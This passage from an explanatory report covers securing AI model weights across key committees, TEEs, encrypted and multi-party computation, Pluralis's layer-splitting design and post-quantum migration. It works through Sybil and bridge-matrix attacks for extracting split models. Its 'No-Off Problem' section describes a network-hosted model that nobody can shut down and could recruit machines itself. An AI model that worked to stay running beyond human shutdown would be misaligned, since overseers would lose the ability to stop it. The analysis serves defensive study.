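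Lit's new service runs on Phala's software but uses newer types of TEE. It is moving from Intel's TDX to AMD's SEV-SNP, and Lit Protocol plans to retire the TDX address on 31 December 2026. The TEE.fail attack extracted keys from both types, which contradicts Lit Protocol's statement that someone with physical access to a TDX machine's memory cannot read its contents. Lit's customers therefore depend on the data centre's physical security as well as the hardware.

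Some developers now plan for the hardware to fail. In *Key Management Protocol For Decentralized Root-of-Trust*, Zhou and Yin assume that an attacker can break a TEE and try to limit the data exposed. Committee members can also keep their shares inside TEEs, which Seal allows. An attacker then has to break into several machines in different places, and a dishonest operator can't simply read out its own share.

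### Compared with one company's key broker

| | One company's key broker | Threshold committee such as Seal's | Confidential blockchain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who could secretly get the model key | The company, or an intruder in its systems | Any five of the eight members | Someone who breaks a TEE with access to the network's secrets |
| What would stop new customers getting it | The company's servers fail, or it closes | Four members or the aggregator go offline | The blockchain stops, or its operators shut it down |
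| Record of who got it | The company's own log | None on the blockchain | Requests on the blockchain, though it may hide the details |
| What the owner can do about a former customer | Refuse further requests | Refuse further requests | Refuse further requests, and keep the key inside the TEE |

Surprisingly for a service built on a blockchain, Seal keeps no record of key requests, because the trial run in the fifth step writes nothing to the ledger. That is also why the trial run is free. Sui's *Security best practices and risk mitigations* advises developers to keep their own logs of who requests and receives keys. A different design could give Alice a public list of approved requests by requiring Bob to post his request on the blockchain before any member answers, but it still wouldn't record members who colluded in private.

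Seal also cannot revoke a key that a user has already fetched, because the private key for a label never changes and opens everything encrypted for that label. Suppose Bob fetched the key for "Alice's model" last year. If Alice removes him from her customer list and then encrypts version 2 for the same label, Bob can open it without asking the committee. To prevent this, Alice has to give every version a new label, so that Bob can open only the versions he had access to before.

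Committees can also shut down. When Lit replaced an earlier network with Naga, Lit Protocol's *Sunsetting Lit V0 (Datil)* told developers that their key pairs would not carry over and they would have to create new ones. A customer of an ordinary company faces the same risk, but usually has a contract and someone to sue. Sui recommends such agreements with Seal's key holders too, which brings back some of the trust in named companies that the design was meant to reduce. Alice should keep her own copy of the model key so that she can move it to another service.

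A developer selling her own model has little need for protection against her own access to it. A committee of key holders mainly protects her against a break-in or an outage at a single key broker, and she can get much of that protection by splitting the key among her own servers at three cloud companies. Independent holders are more useful when the model has several owners. The five hospitals that jointly own a diagnostic model could each hold a key share and require three hospitals to approve every new user. They don't need a blockchain for this because they know one another and can put their obligations in a contract.

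## Can a model be run so that nobody ever holds all its weights?

A committee like Seal's splits only the key, so once Bob has the key, his computer can decrypt the whole model. To avoid that, one computer would have to run the model while its weights stay encrypted, or several would have to run it together, each holding only a share of the weights. Cryptographic methods exist for both, but they are very slow. It is much faster to give each participant a few of the model's layers, and in May 2026 the company Pluralis Research proposed a way to stop participants from collecting all the layers.

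### Computing on encrypted numbers

Homomorphic encryption lets a computer add and multiply encrypted numbers without decrypting them. In a toy version, the secret key is 1,001, and Alice encrypts a number by adding a random multiple of 1,001 to it. She might turn 5 into 5 + 7 × 1,001 = 7,012, and 3 into 3 + 4 × 1,001 = 4,007. A server that doesn't know the key can multiply the two and get 28,097,084. Alice divides this by 1,001 and keeps the remainder, which is 15.

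The toy version is easy to break, so real schemes also hide each number with random noise. This noise builds up as the server calculates. Before it corrupts the result, the server has to reduce the noise in a slow step called bootstrapping.

In principle, Alice could encrypt her weights this way and let Bob run the model himself. His computer would produce an encrypted answer that only Alice could decrypt, so she could refuse or charge for each use. But she would need to know that she was decrypting an answer, because Bob could instead send her some encrypted weights, disguised by adding random numbers, and subtract those numbers from what she sent back. *Cerium* (2025), which describes a system for running models on encrypted prompts, notes that homomorphic encryption doesn't by itself show that a computer did the right calculation.

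Most researchers encrypt the user's prompt instead of the weights, which stay readable on the server. *Efficient Decoding Methods for Language Models on Encrypted Data* (2025) describes both this arrangement and one with encrypted weights. Encrypting the weights is likely to be slower, because the server has to multiply encrypted weights by encrypted intermediate results. *General Linear-Layer Algorithms for Privacy-Preserving Transformer Inference* (2026) singles out multiplying two encrypted numbers as especially compute-intensive.

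The best published speeds are therefore for hiding prompts, not weights. *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) and a paper on a system called Themis (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) report how long a server takes to process an encrypted prompt of 128 tokens. *Cachemir* (Yu, Soto and colleagues, 2026) and *Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding* (Kanpak and Unat, 2026) report how long it takes to produce each new token.

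| Source | Model | Hardware | Task | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| You and colleagues | Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | One RTX PRO 6000 GPU | Process 128 tokens | 85 seconds |
| You and colleagues | The same | Eight RTX PRO 6000 GPUs | Process 128 tokens | 22 seconds |
| Fan and colleagues | The same | One H100 GPU | Process 128 tokens | 366 seconds |
| Yu and colleagues | The same | GPU | Produce one token | Under 100 seconds |
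| Kanpak and Unat | GPT-2 small, 124 million parameters | One H100 GPU | Produce one token | 544 seconds |

At 100 seconds a token, a 300-token answer would take more than eight hours. Kanpak and Unat's server also chooses each token under encryption, so the user can go offline until the answer is ready. In earlier systems, the user's computer has to decrypt each result, choose the next token and encrypt it.

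Involving the user's computer can also expose the weights. *Feasibility of Homomorphic Inference for a Genomic Foundation Model* (2026) tested a system in which the user's computer helps with some steps and so sees intermediate results. A dishonest user could work out the weights of each segment of the model by ordinary regression on that segment's inputs and outputs. The paper therefore calls the secrecy of the weights "operational rather than cryptographic".

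### Splitting every weight into shares

In secure multi-party computation, each server holds a random-looking share of every weight. For example, Alice can split a weight of 7 into 19 and −12 and give one number to each of two servers. As with the shares of a key, real systems keep only remainders, so one share reveals nothing about the weight.

If the input is 5 and isn't secret, each server multiplies its share by 5. The results, 95 and −60, add up to 35. If the input is secret too, the servers need some random numbers that nobody has used before, say a = 2 and b = 3, and their product, c = 6. Each server holds only a share of each. Together they reveal two differences, 7 − 2 = 5 and 5 − 3 = 2, which disclose nothing because a and b are random. The product of the weight and the input is then

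c + 5b + 2a + 5 × 2 = 6 + 15 + 4 + 10 = 35,

and each server can calculate its share of this from its shares of a, b and c. A language model also contains steps that aren't simple additions and multiplications, and for these the servers need more elaborate calculations.

Alice can delete her own copy after splitting it, and then nobody holds the weights. The mathematics guarantees that no server can learn them alone, provided the servers follow the rules. If all the servers pool their shares, they can recover the model by adding them up. In many systems, the model's owner and the customer instead carry out the calculation together. This hides the weights from the customer, but the owner still has them all.

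In *PUMA*, Dong, Lu and colleagues (2023) ran LLaMA-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, at about 5 minutes per token while keeping both weights and prompts secret. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) reports about 8 minutes per token for BumbleBee, a two-party system that runs the same model on CPUs.

GPUs have since made this approach faster. The best earlier system of this kind ran the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 in 38 seconds, and *FuseFSS* (Ma, Li and Schmid, 2026) ran smaller language models 1.24 to 1.50 times as fast as that system did. *FuseFSS* uses two servers and random numbers prepared in advance. It treats the weights as public by default but also works with weights split into shares.

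Systems that relax the guarantee can be much faster. *PermLLM* (2024), which does some of the hardest steps on ordinary numbers in a shuffled order, reports 3 seconds per token for a 6-billion-parameter model. Nillion's *Papers* lists a similar system, Fission, which is up to eight times as fast as earlier work. But shuffling protects less than secret sharing does. *Hidden No More* describes an attack on the privacy of users' prompts that works against several defences based on shuffling or added noise.

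The assumption that servers don't collude also affects speed. *Beyond Latency* (2026) points out that collusion is hard to rule out when all the servers are in one place, possibly under one provider, so tests over slower, long-distance connections are more realistic. Most of these systems assume that every server follows the protocol. According to *SMASH*, existing systems that protect against cheating servers suffer a "performance collapse" with large models.

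*From Models to Services* (2026) surveys 50 ways to secure hosted models and concludes that these cryptographic methods give the strongest guarantees, but that most tests use only small models and the methods still run orders of magnitude slower than normal. A TEE usually slows a large model by only a few per cent, so for now it is far more practical for a company that wants to hide the weights from whoever runs the servers, despite the physical attacks.

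### Giving each participant a few layers

A language model is a sequence of layers, so a network can give each participant a few consecutive layers to run. Each participant's machine receives intermediate results from the previous one, processes them and sends them on. The machines use ordinary weights, so the main delay comes from sending data over the internet. In *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem*, Long (2024) reports that Petals, a volunteer network, produced up to 6 tokens a second from a model with 70 billion parameters. That is about 1,800 times as fast as PUMA ran a model one-tenth the size.

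This approach hides much less. Participants can read and copy the layers they hold, and *Prompt Inference Attack on Distributed Large Language Model Inference Frameworks* (2025) warns that the intermediate results may expose the user's prompt.

A patient participant can also collect the whole model. Bob joins, saves the layers he receives, leaves, and rejoins under a new name to get different ones. Security researchers call the use of many false identities a Sybil attack. Long, Koneputugodage and colleagues (2026), in *Unextractable Protocol Models*, estimate his chance of getting every part as

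(pRT)^S,

where

- p is the fraction of the network's machines that he controls
- R is the number of copies of each part running at the same time
- T is the number of time steps, with places assigned at random in each
- S is the number of parts in the model.

Bob's chance of getting a particular part is about pR in one step, and about pRT over T steps. He needs all S parts, so the formula raises this to the power S.

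Suppose Bob controls 1% of the machines (p = 0.01), and the network runs four copies of each of eight parts (R = 4, S = 8). The formula puts his chance of collecting all eight parts at 100% after 25 steps. This rough approximation overstates the risk as pRT approaches 1, but the paper's fuller version still gives him a 32% chance after 50 steps and 87% after 100. Splitting a model this way protects it only if the network can stop people from rejoining.

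### Parts that fit only at the same time

Pluralis Research wants many people to train a model together and share the income from it. If one of them could copy the finished model and sell access for less, the others would have little reason to contribute. Long and colleagues at Pluralis therefore designed Unextractable Protocol Models, which keep changing the parts of the model so that old parts don't fit new ones.

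1. The machine with one part picks a random matrix T (a table of numbers) and calculates its inverse, the matrix that undoes it. This T is different from the number of time steps in the formulas.
2. It multiplies its last weights by T and sends the pair to the machine with the next part.
3. The next machine multiplies its first weights by the inverse.
4. Both machines delete T and its inverse.
5. They repeat this regularly, for example every 30 seconds, as do the machines at every other boundary.

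The first machine's results now come out scrambled, and the second machine's weights unscramble them, so the model gives the same answers as before.

For example, suppose the first and second parts are two-by-two matrices, V and U. A semicolon separates the rows, so V = (2 0; 1 1) has first row (2 0) and second row (1 1). The network changes both parts twice.

| Time | New T | First part, V | Second part, U |
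|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None yet | (2 0; 1 1) | (1 1; 0 3) |
| 1 | (0 1; −1 0) | (0 2; −1 1) | (0 −3; 1 1) |
| 2 | (−1 0; 0 1) | (0 2; 1 1) | (0 3; 1 1) |

At time 0, multiplying the input (1, 1) by V gives (1 × 2 + 1 × 1, 1 × 0 + 1 × 1) = (3, 1), and multiplying that by U gives (3 × 1 + 1 × 0, 3 × 1 + 1 × 3) = (3, 6). At time 2, the intermediate result for the same input is (1, 3) instead, but the output after U is still (3, 6).

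Suppose Bob saved V at time 0 and U at time 2. His V turns (1, 1) into (3, 1), but his U turns that into (1, 10). To make the parts fit, he needs the product of the T matrices from times 1 and 2, which Long and colleagues call the bridge matrix.

Participants see the T matrices for their own boundaries, so Bob can convert parts that are one step apart. The network therefore makes newcomers wait two steps before they get a part.

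### The odds of collecting a matching set

The layers of modern language models also have connections that carry data past some of the calculations. These connections tie the changes at a part's two ends together. Long and colleagues argue that Bob therefore needs all the parts from within three consecutive steps, and estimate his chance of success as

(T − 2)(3pR)^S.

With the same numbers as before, his chance of getting a particular part within three steps is about 3 × 0.01 × 4 = 12%. His chance of getting all eight is 0.12^8, or about 1 in 23 million. A run of T steps contains T − 2 sets of three consecutive steps, so his chance of success is about 0.00004 after 1,000 steps and about 0.004 after 86,400 steps, which is 30 days at one step every 30 seconds.

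Bob's chance rises quickly if he has more machines. If he has 3% of the machines instead of 1%, the paper's fuller formula puts his chance within 30 days above 99%. Extra copies of each part make the network more reliable but also help Bob. Doubling the copies from four to eight raises his estimated chance after 1,000 steps from 0.00004 to about 0.01.

There also seems to be a shortcut that the estimate leaves out. Suppose Bob holds parts 1 and 2 at the same time on Monday, and parts 2 and 3 at the same time on Friday. His two copies of part 2 contain the same underlying weights, so he can calculate the bridge matrix by comparing them. He can then make Friday's part 3 fit Monday's part 2. In the small example, someone with V from time 0 and time 2 can solve

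(2 0; 1 1) × B = (0 2; 1 1)

and get B = (0 1; 1 0), which is the missing bridge.

With this shortcut, Bob no longer needs all eight parts within three steps. He only needs to hold each pair of neighbouring parts within three steps at some point. Long and colleagues give a formula for this easier condition, which they apply to networks without the extra connections:

((T − 2)(3pR)²)^(S−1).

For the example network, the fuller version gives Bob more than a 99.9% chance after 1,000 steps, or about eight hours. The comparison works best on a finished model, because training also changes the underlying weights.

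The network could make this attack harder by always giving each machine the same part of the model, as Long and colleagues recommend for other reasons. It could also stop any participant from holding more than one part, but then it would have to recognise Bob when he returns under another name, which the changing matrices were meant to make unnecessary.

### Tests on small models

Long and colleagues applied 10,000 rounds of changes to two open-weight models, Qwen 2.5 (0.5 billion parameters) and Llama 3.2 (1 billion). At 32-bit precision, the models' perplexity (a measure of how poorly they predict text) rose by less than 0.01. At lower precision, rounding errors eventually made the models unusable unless each machine kept a high-precision copy of its weights on disk and applied the changes to that copy.

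Changing the 1-billion-parameter model every 30 seconds slowed its answers by about 3% and used about 10% more GPU memory and 0.1% more bandwidth. Training GPT-2 models with the changes took 1.6% longer and produced nearly identical results. These were simulations on a single machine, so they don't show how the method would perform over the internet.

The researchers also tested whether an attacker with a full set of mismatched parts could repair the model by training it further. They treated every layer of the 1-billion-parameter Llama as a separate part and combined layers from different times. The combined model had a perplexity above 60,000, about as bad as a model with random weights. Reducing this to 20 took at least 60% of the tokens needed to train a new model to the same level, and reaching 17 took about 80%.

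This evidence is encouraging, but it covers only one small model and one method of repair, retraining the model's weights. To save computation, an attacker might leave the weights unchanged and look only for the bridge matrix at each boundary, which has about 4.2 million numbers in this model. The paper reports no test of that. A large model split into eight parts might also be easier to repair, because it would have only seven mismatched boundaries, with many intact layers between them.

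The result also falls short of Long's original goal. In 2024 he defined an unextractable model as one that nobody can extract with less computing power than it takes to train a new one. Long and colleagues now argue that even 10% of the training cost would probably be too much for an attacker. If a model cost $100 million to train, an extraction cost of $10 million (10%) or $60 million (60%) would deter most participants but not a state.

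Bob may also be able to solve for the bridge matrix directly if he sees the intermediate results for the same input at two different times. He is unlikely to see the same input twice by chance, but if he also controls a machine earlier in the sequence, he could use it to send the same false results both times. Long and colleagues suggest comparing each machine's results with those of other copies of the same part, and expelling any machine whose results look unusual.

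### Why these tests are not a proof

With secret sharing, nobody can extract the weights from a single server's share, however much computing power they have. Homomorphic encryption gives a slightly weaker guarantee, that breaking it would require solving a mathematical problem researchers believe is extremely hard. Long and colleagues have no such proof that a thief can't match the parts. They show that the attacks they tried take a lot of computing power, but someone may find a better one.

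Nobody seems to have published an attack on Unextractable Protocol Models, but researchers have broken several other schemes that scramble weights. Most of these schemes are designed to protect a model on a customer's device with a small TEE and an ordinary GPU. The TEE scrambles the weights, the GPU does most of the calculations with them, and the TEE unscrambles the results. *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (2026) describes many of these schemes as heuristic combinations of algebraic tricks.

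- ShadowNet shuffles and rescales the weights and adds a mask of random numbers. *No Privacy Left Outside* (2023) shows how to remove the mask, and then uses a similar public model to work out the original order.
- *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (2026) attacks a design that shuffles the weights and reuses a fixed set of random numbers to save time. An attacker can recover the secret order layer by layer until all the weights are exposed.
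- ArrowCloak shuffles and rescales the weights and adds a mask with a simple mathematical structure. *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (2026) breaks it by exploiting that structure, without any of the original weights, the secrets or the training data, and without sending the model a single question.

These attacks wouldn't work unchanged on Pluralis's design, which mixes all the numbers at a boundary with fresh random matrices instead of just reordering and rescaling them. But the attacks show that weights can look random and still contain enough structure for an attacker to undo the scrambling. Long and colleagues acknowledge that their matrices also leave some properties of the weights unchanged. Independent researchers should seriously try to break the design before anyone relies on it for a valuable model.

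### A model that nobody can switch off

If the design did work, it would create a different problem. A company can switch off a model on its own servers, but no single person could switch off a model in a network like the one Pluralis proposes. Long raised this objection himself in 2024, calling it the "No-Off Problem". He considers it the most significant long-term risk of Protocol Learning, his name for training models across a network of paid participants who share ownership.

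Long argues that the model keeps running as long as enough machines stay online to hold all its parts. To stop it, the participants would have to withdraw at about the same time. They would lose income by withdrawing, and would lose more if the model was more capable. New participants would also have a reason to take their places. Long adds that a model able to influence people could recruit more machines itself.

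Long describes one possible way to stop the network from training a model. Outsiders could spend large sums to join during training and deliberately contribute bad updates until the training failed. But the network needs to detect bad updates to protect itself from ordinary saboteurs, and the better it gets at this, the less effective the method becomes. If the network could check every contribution with little computation, Long thinks the only remaining option might be physical, such as cutting communication lines.

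Long nevertheless argues that Protocol Learning would reduce the overall risk from advanced AI. The training data and methods would be public, so outsiders could look for hidden dangers, which they can't do with a company's secret model. Smaller countries and organisations could own part of a leading model instead of depending on a few companies. Cooperation might also reduce the competition between companies that tempts them to neglect safety. People can remove an open-weight model's safeguards in private, but nobody could extract the weights of a Protocol Learning model, so any change to it would need the agreement of many participants.

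These are real advantages, but most of them concern other risks. Publishing the training data doesn't help anyone stop a model that turns out to be dangerous, and participants who share the model's income have a reason to vote against stopping it. The design compares better with open weights, which a developer can't recall either, because the network at least depends on its participants' continued cooperation. The model would stop working if every copy of a single part disappeared. But participants aren't told which part they hold, so it would be hard for a concerned group to remove all the copies of one.

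In 2026, Long and colleagues conceded that their design prevents people from inspecting or disabling the weights, and that it could help someone host a harmful service without fear of a takedown. They suggested that a diverse group of participants monitor the model's behaviour, enforce rules on its use and publish regular measurements. These measures could reveal a problem, but the participants would still have to shut the model down at their own expense.

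## How long will encryption protect weights that anyone can copy?

Methods that split a model among strangers are either very slow or too new to rely on, so a developer who uses public storage still depends on encrypting the file. Anyone can download the encrypted file from a network such as IPFS and keep it until someone finds a flaw in the encryption or builds a computer that can break it. Security engineers call this "harvest now, decrypt later". NSA's *Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2023) warned that attackers could do this to sensitive data with a future quantum computer, which would use quantum physics to solve certain problems much faster than ordinary computers can.

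A collector who waits ten years would pay only about $270 to keep one copy of Alice's 1-terabyte file, at Filecoin's price of $2.50 per TiB per month. If Alice has put the file on a permanent storage network such as Arweave, the collector doesn't have to pay for storage at all.

If she keeps the encrypted file in a private cloud account instead, a collector has to break in before copying it. When an encryption method starts to look weak, she can encrypt the file again with a better one and delete the old version, whereas on a public network the old version would remain available. This doesn't protect copies someone has already stolen, but there are probably few of them.

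### Which parts a quantum computer would break

Alice encrypts the weights themselves with a symmetric cipher, usually AES-256, which uses a 256-bit key. Without a shortcut, a thief has to try the 2^256 possible keys. A quantum computer running Grover's algorithm would need only about 2^128 steps, the square root of that number. At a trillion steps a second, this would still take about 10 billion billion years, and a million such computers together would be only a thousand times as fast. Nobody has proved that AES has no shortcut, but cryptographers expect AES-256 to withstand quantum computers.

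Public-key encryption is more vulnerable because the public key contains enough information to work out the private key, and only the difficulty of the calculation stops anyone from doing so. In a toy version of how Alice and Bob agree on a secret for wrapping the model key, everyone knows the numbers 5 and 23.

1. Bob picks the private key 6. His public key is the remainder when 5^6 is divided by 23, which is 8.
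2. Alice picks the one-time private key 15. Her public key is the remainder of 5^15, which is 19.
3. Alice raises Bob's 8 to the power 15, and Bob raises Alice's 19 to the power 6. Both get a remainder of 2, their shared secret.

A thief who sees 8 and 19 must find that Bob's private key is 6 or that Alice's is 15, and with numbers this small he can try every possibility. Most modern systems use points on an elliptic curve instead of powers, and private keys of about 256 bits. The best published attacks by ordinary computers on a well-chosen curve of that size take about 2^128 steps. But a large quantum computer could find the private key quickly with Shor's algorithm, published in 1994. The same algorithm would also break RSA, the other common kind of public-key encryption. The Tom's Hardware article *U.S. National Security Agency Issues Update on Quantum-Resistant Encryption* quotes the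 NSA's warning that such a quantum computer would undermine widely used key exchanges and digital signatures.

| Part of the system | Expected to withstand a quantum computer? | What a thief could do if it failed |
|---|---|---|
| AES-256 encryption of the weights | Yes | Read the weights |
| 32-byte hashes and content identifiers | Yes | Replace the file unnoticed |
| A model key wrapped with RSA or an elliptic curve | No | Unwrap the key and read the weights |
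| Common signatures on files, attestations and blockchain transactions | No | Forge new ones |
| Shamir's secret sharing | Yes, with any computer | Recover a key from too few shares |
| Threshold decryption built on elliptic curves | No | Calculate the master key without any of its holders |

Seal's identity-based encryption belongs in the last row. Anyone can see the committee's public key, and a thief who could calculate the master key from it wouldn't need help from any of the committee's members.

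### One weak entry on a ledger

In Ali and colleagues' protocol, the blockchain records Bob's public key, Alice's one-time public key and the wrapped model key. If a thief can break the key agreement, he can use these records to calculate the shared secret and unwrap the 32-byte model key. He can then decrypt the whole terabyte of weights without attacking AES.

With 1,000 customers, the ledger holds 1,000 wrapped copies of the same model key, and a thief needs to unwrap only one of them. If 999 customers switch to stronger keys and one doesn't, that customer's entry still exposes the file.

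Alice can greatly reduce this risk by publishing the encrypted file but not the wrapped keys. If a key broker sends each key over a private connection, a thief also needs a recording of that connection. A thief who has only the file must break AES-256.

### What the agencies and companies disclosed

A mathematical discovery could break a public-key method before anyone builds a large quantum computer. On 2 December 2026, the NSA, CISA (the US government's civilian cybersecurity agency) and the White House's cyber office said in a joint statement that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography in use. The agencies wrote that the recent advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" to that cryptography. They did not name the affected systems.

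The same day, the NSA separately urged owners, operators and suppliers of national security systems to "immediately accelerate" their move to quantum-resistant encryption. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, report that the agency tells operators to remove several methods the government has not approved, without stating that any of them is broken. It also suggests that larger versions of older methods, such as RSA with 3,072-bit keys, may serve as a stopgap. The NSA added that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to decrypt later.

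In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI said their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models (Anthropic, 2026). The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so they have always existed, and they don't affect the new standards that NIST has issued to resist quantum computers. Both companies now plan to finish moving their own systems to quantum-resistant methods in the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now.

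Neither the agencies nor the two companies have said which methods are weak. Experts, including Valsorda (2026) in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, have tried to infer this from what the NSA's guidance singles out, but nobody has officially confirmed their conclusions. More details may be slow to emerge. Soghoian (2026) writes in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that those who know appear to be sworn to secrecy. He also cites a Reuters report of 6 December that the NSA had already stopped the companies' AI research on cryptography and had proposed rules for any further work, including security clearances and a first look at the findings.

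The assurance that there is no "widespread" threat is less comforting for someone guarding a valuable model than for an ordinary web user. *Die Kurve, die keiner nennt* (2026) quotes two Mozilla cryptographers who thought the discoveries might pose an "immediate but narrow threat" from well-equipped states to valuable targets, though they had not been told what the discoveries were. A leading model's key would be such a target. This is a reason to replace vulnerable key wrapping soon, but it doesn't show that anyone can open a particular file today.

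### Browsers set a date

Browser makers have begun to drop P-256, one of the most common elliptic curves. Google announced in *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026) that from 15 March 2027 Chrome will stop trusting keys that use P-256 if they belong to certificate authorities, the organisations that vouch for a website's identity. People who visit a site with an affected certificate will then see a full-page warning.

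*Why your CA is about to have a busy December* (Hurst, 2026) estimates that about one in four unexpired web certificates comes from an authority with such a key, though nearly all of them will expire before the deadline. A website's own key may still use P-256 for now. *Google, Mozilla move to ditch widely used cryptographic standard after NSA warning* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that Mozilla is also dropping the standard, but *Die Kurve, die keiner nennt* describes Mozilla's plans as less firm than Google's.

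Chrome's rule makes it harder to impersonate a model hub, but it doesn't protect recorded downloads. Their protection depends on how the browser and server agree on a key for each connection. *Is your key exchange post-quantum?* (2026) reports that Chrome, Firefox and Edge have supported a quantum-resistant method since late 2024 and Safari since September 2025, but the server has to support it too. Chrome's rule also doesn't cover private certificate authorities, so a company that uses its own for an internal key broker has to decide for itself when to change.

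### How the replacements work

In August 2024, NIST completed its first three standards for post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist attacks by quantum computers. ML-KEM lets two parties agree on a secret key, while ML-DSA and SLH-DSA produce digital signatures. All three run on ordinary computers.

ML-KEM hides a secret behind small errors. In a toy version, Bob's secret is 17, and every result is replaced by its remainder after division by 101. He publishes two pairs of numbers, and in each pair the second number is the first times 17, plus an error of 1.

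- 5 × 17 + 1 = 86
- 12 × 17 + 1 = 205, which leaves 3

To send Bob a 1, Alice adds the pairs together to get (17, 89), then adds 50 to the second number. This gives 139, which leaves a remainder of 38 when divided by 101. To send a 0, she would leave out the 50. Bob receives (17, 38) and calculates 38 − 17 × 17 = −251, which leaves a remainder of 52. This is close to 50, so he reads a 1. He would have read a result close to 0 as a 0.

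Without the errors, anyone could find 17 with simple algebra. The errors make all known methods impractical when the secret consists of hundreds of numbers instead of one. The real scheme also adds new errors whenever someone encrypts.

ML-KEM and ML-DSA rely on structured lattices, a newer kind of mathematics than RSA uses. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published a theoretical attack on structured lattices, but says it is unrelated to the undisclosed weaknesses. The attack needs a quantum computer and beats existing methods only at key sizes much larger than those in use, according to TechSpot's *Tech giants and NSA urge encryption overhaul following undisclosed AI discoveries*. Anthropic still recommends both standards, but says it is "somewhat less confident" in their mathematics over the long run (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*). NIST (2026) reviewed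 the research Anthropic reported and remains confident in its standards.

One way to deal with this doubt is to combine ML-KEM with an older method, so that a thief has to break both. Google recommends this for web connections.

### Moving Alice's system

1. Alice lists every place where her system uses public keys, including wrapped keys, connections to the key broker, signatures, attestations and blockchain accounts.
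2. She switches the connections to the combined method, so that nobody can harvest keys from new traffic.
3. Bob and her other customers each create an ML-KEM key pair and send her the public key in a way that proves it is theirs.
4. She encrypts the next version of the model with a new AES-256 key and wraps that key for each customer using both methods. She refuses customers who have only an old key.
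5. She signs the new version with ML-DSA, and Bob's software stops accepting files that have only an old signature.

The confidentiality steps come first because a thief can record a key exchange now and use it years later, whereas a forged signature is useful only while someone still accepts it.

The extra data is tiny compared with the weights. Valsorda notes that the NSA's rules for national security systems require the largest versions, ML-KEM-1024 and ML-DSA-87. ML-KEM-1024 adds 1,568 bytes to each wrapped key, or about 1.6 megabytes for 1,000 customers, and an ML-DSA-87 signature is 4,627 bytes. Cost is no reason to keep the old method on a ledger either, because storing 1,568 bytes on Ethereum fills 49 slots and would cost about 11 cents at the late-November price.

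Threshold services are harder to convert, because NIST's three standards include no replacement for identity-based encryption. Alice could split the model key with Shamir's method and encrypt each share under a different member's ML-KEM key. Eight wrapped shares would take about 13 kilobytes, but she would have to prepare new shares whenever the membership changed.

Hardware may be even harder to upgrade. NVIDIA builds a GPU's signing key into the chip at the factory, so a software update may not be enough to change how the GPU signs attestations. The NSA warned that buying equipment without quantum-resistant protection could "require costly hardware replacement".

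### What Alice can't take back

None of these steps protects the version that is already public. Alice can rewrap its model key with ML-KEM, but the old wrapped key stays on the ledger and still opens the old file. She can also re-encrypt the weights under a new key, but collectors already have the first encrypted copy.

Broken signatures are easier to repair than broken encryption. Suppose Alice signed a genuine model in 2026 and someone learns to forge such signatures in 2030. If a public log recorded her signature in 2026, and the log is still trustworthy, Bob can tell her signature from a later forgery. She can also sign the same file again with ML-DSA. Secrecy can't be restored this way, because a thief who has decrypted the weights can keep them.

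### How long the secret has to last

The cryptographer Michele Mosca suggested a simple test for when to migrate. If the time the change will take plus the time the data has to stay secret is longer than the old encryption will last, some data will be exposed too early. For example, if Alice needs one year to change her system and each model has to stay secret for three years, the old encryption has to last four years. Nobody outside a small group can now estimate well how long it will last, because the December disclosures might have shortened that time for some methods.

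Official timetables give a rough idea of how long the change takes. *NSA urges immediate shift to safer, new encryption* (Sabin, 2026) gives Google's target as 2029. For US agencies, Otto gives a deadline of 2030, while Matishak and Martin give 2035 for the whole change, with earlier deadlines of 2030 for key exchange and 2031 for signatures in the most important systems. If Alice kept publishing keys wrapped with the old method until 2029, the last of them would have to stay secure until 2032.

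The commercial value of weights can fade much sooner. Meta released LLaMA's successor within five months of the leak, so someone who copied LLaMA in encrypted form and decrypted it in 2033 would gain almost nothing commercially. But old weights can keep some value if the developer builds later models from them, because a rival could study the old weights to learn how the newer models work or how to attack them.

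A model that can help someone build a biological weapon is still dangerous after better models appear. Its owner would need to keep it secret until society had defences against that use, or until the same help was available elsewhere and secrecy achieved little. Nobody can predict either date. Old models also tend to get cheaper to run, so a thief who decrypts the file in ten years may need much less money to use it.

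Private training data can need the longest protection. Models sometimes memorise parts of their training text, and anyone with the weights can search for those parts without limits or monitoring. If the five hospitals trained their diagnostic model on patients' records, the model might be obsolete in three years, but a 20-year-old patient's diagnosis could stay sensitive for 60 more years. No one can responsibly promise that today's public-key encryption will last that long, so the hospitals should remove identifying details before training and keep even the encrypted weights off public storage.

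## What do decentralised AI networks now running do with their weights?

Several blockchain projects train, store or run AI models on machines that belong to many different people. Most of these models have open weights, and the secrecy the projects offer mainly protects users' prompts, although they advertise AI that is private, encrypted or owned by its users.

### Networks that give the weights away

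Prime Intellect, a company that develops ways to train models on computers that are far apart, released the 32-billion-parameter INTELLECT-2 in May 2025. Computers around the world carried out its reinforcement learning. INTELLECT-3 followed in November with 107 billion parameters. According to Prime Intellect's *INTELLECT-3*, the company published the model's weights, training software, datasets and tests. The files are on Hugging Face, where the main version has about 2,800 recent downloads, according to the collection page, Prime Intellect's *INTELLECT-3* (2025).

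Nous Research runs Psyche, a network whose contributors lend GPUs to train a shared model. The company's *Democratizing AI* explains that the Solana blockchain coordinates the machines and that a compression method cuts the data they exchange by several orders of magnitude. According to *ANNOUNCING NOUS PSYCHE ON SOLANA*, the company planned to screen contributors itself during the test phase and let anyone join later. It describes the training runs as "fully in the open" in *The Next Phase of Psyche*. Hermes 4.3 builds on an open 36-billion-parameter model from ByteDance and is the company's first production model to get all its further training on Psyche. *Introducing Hermes 4.3* links to the trained model on Hugging Face.

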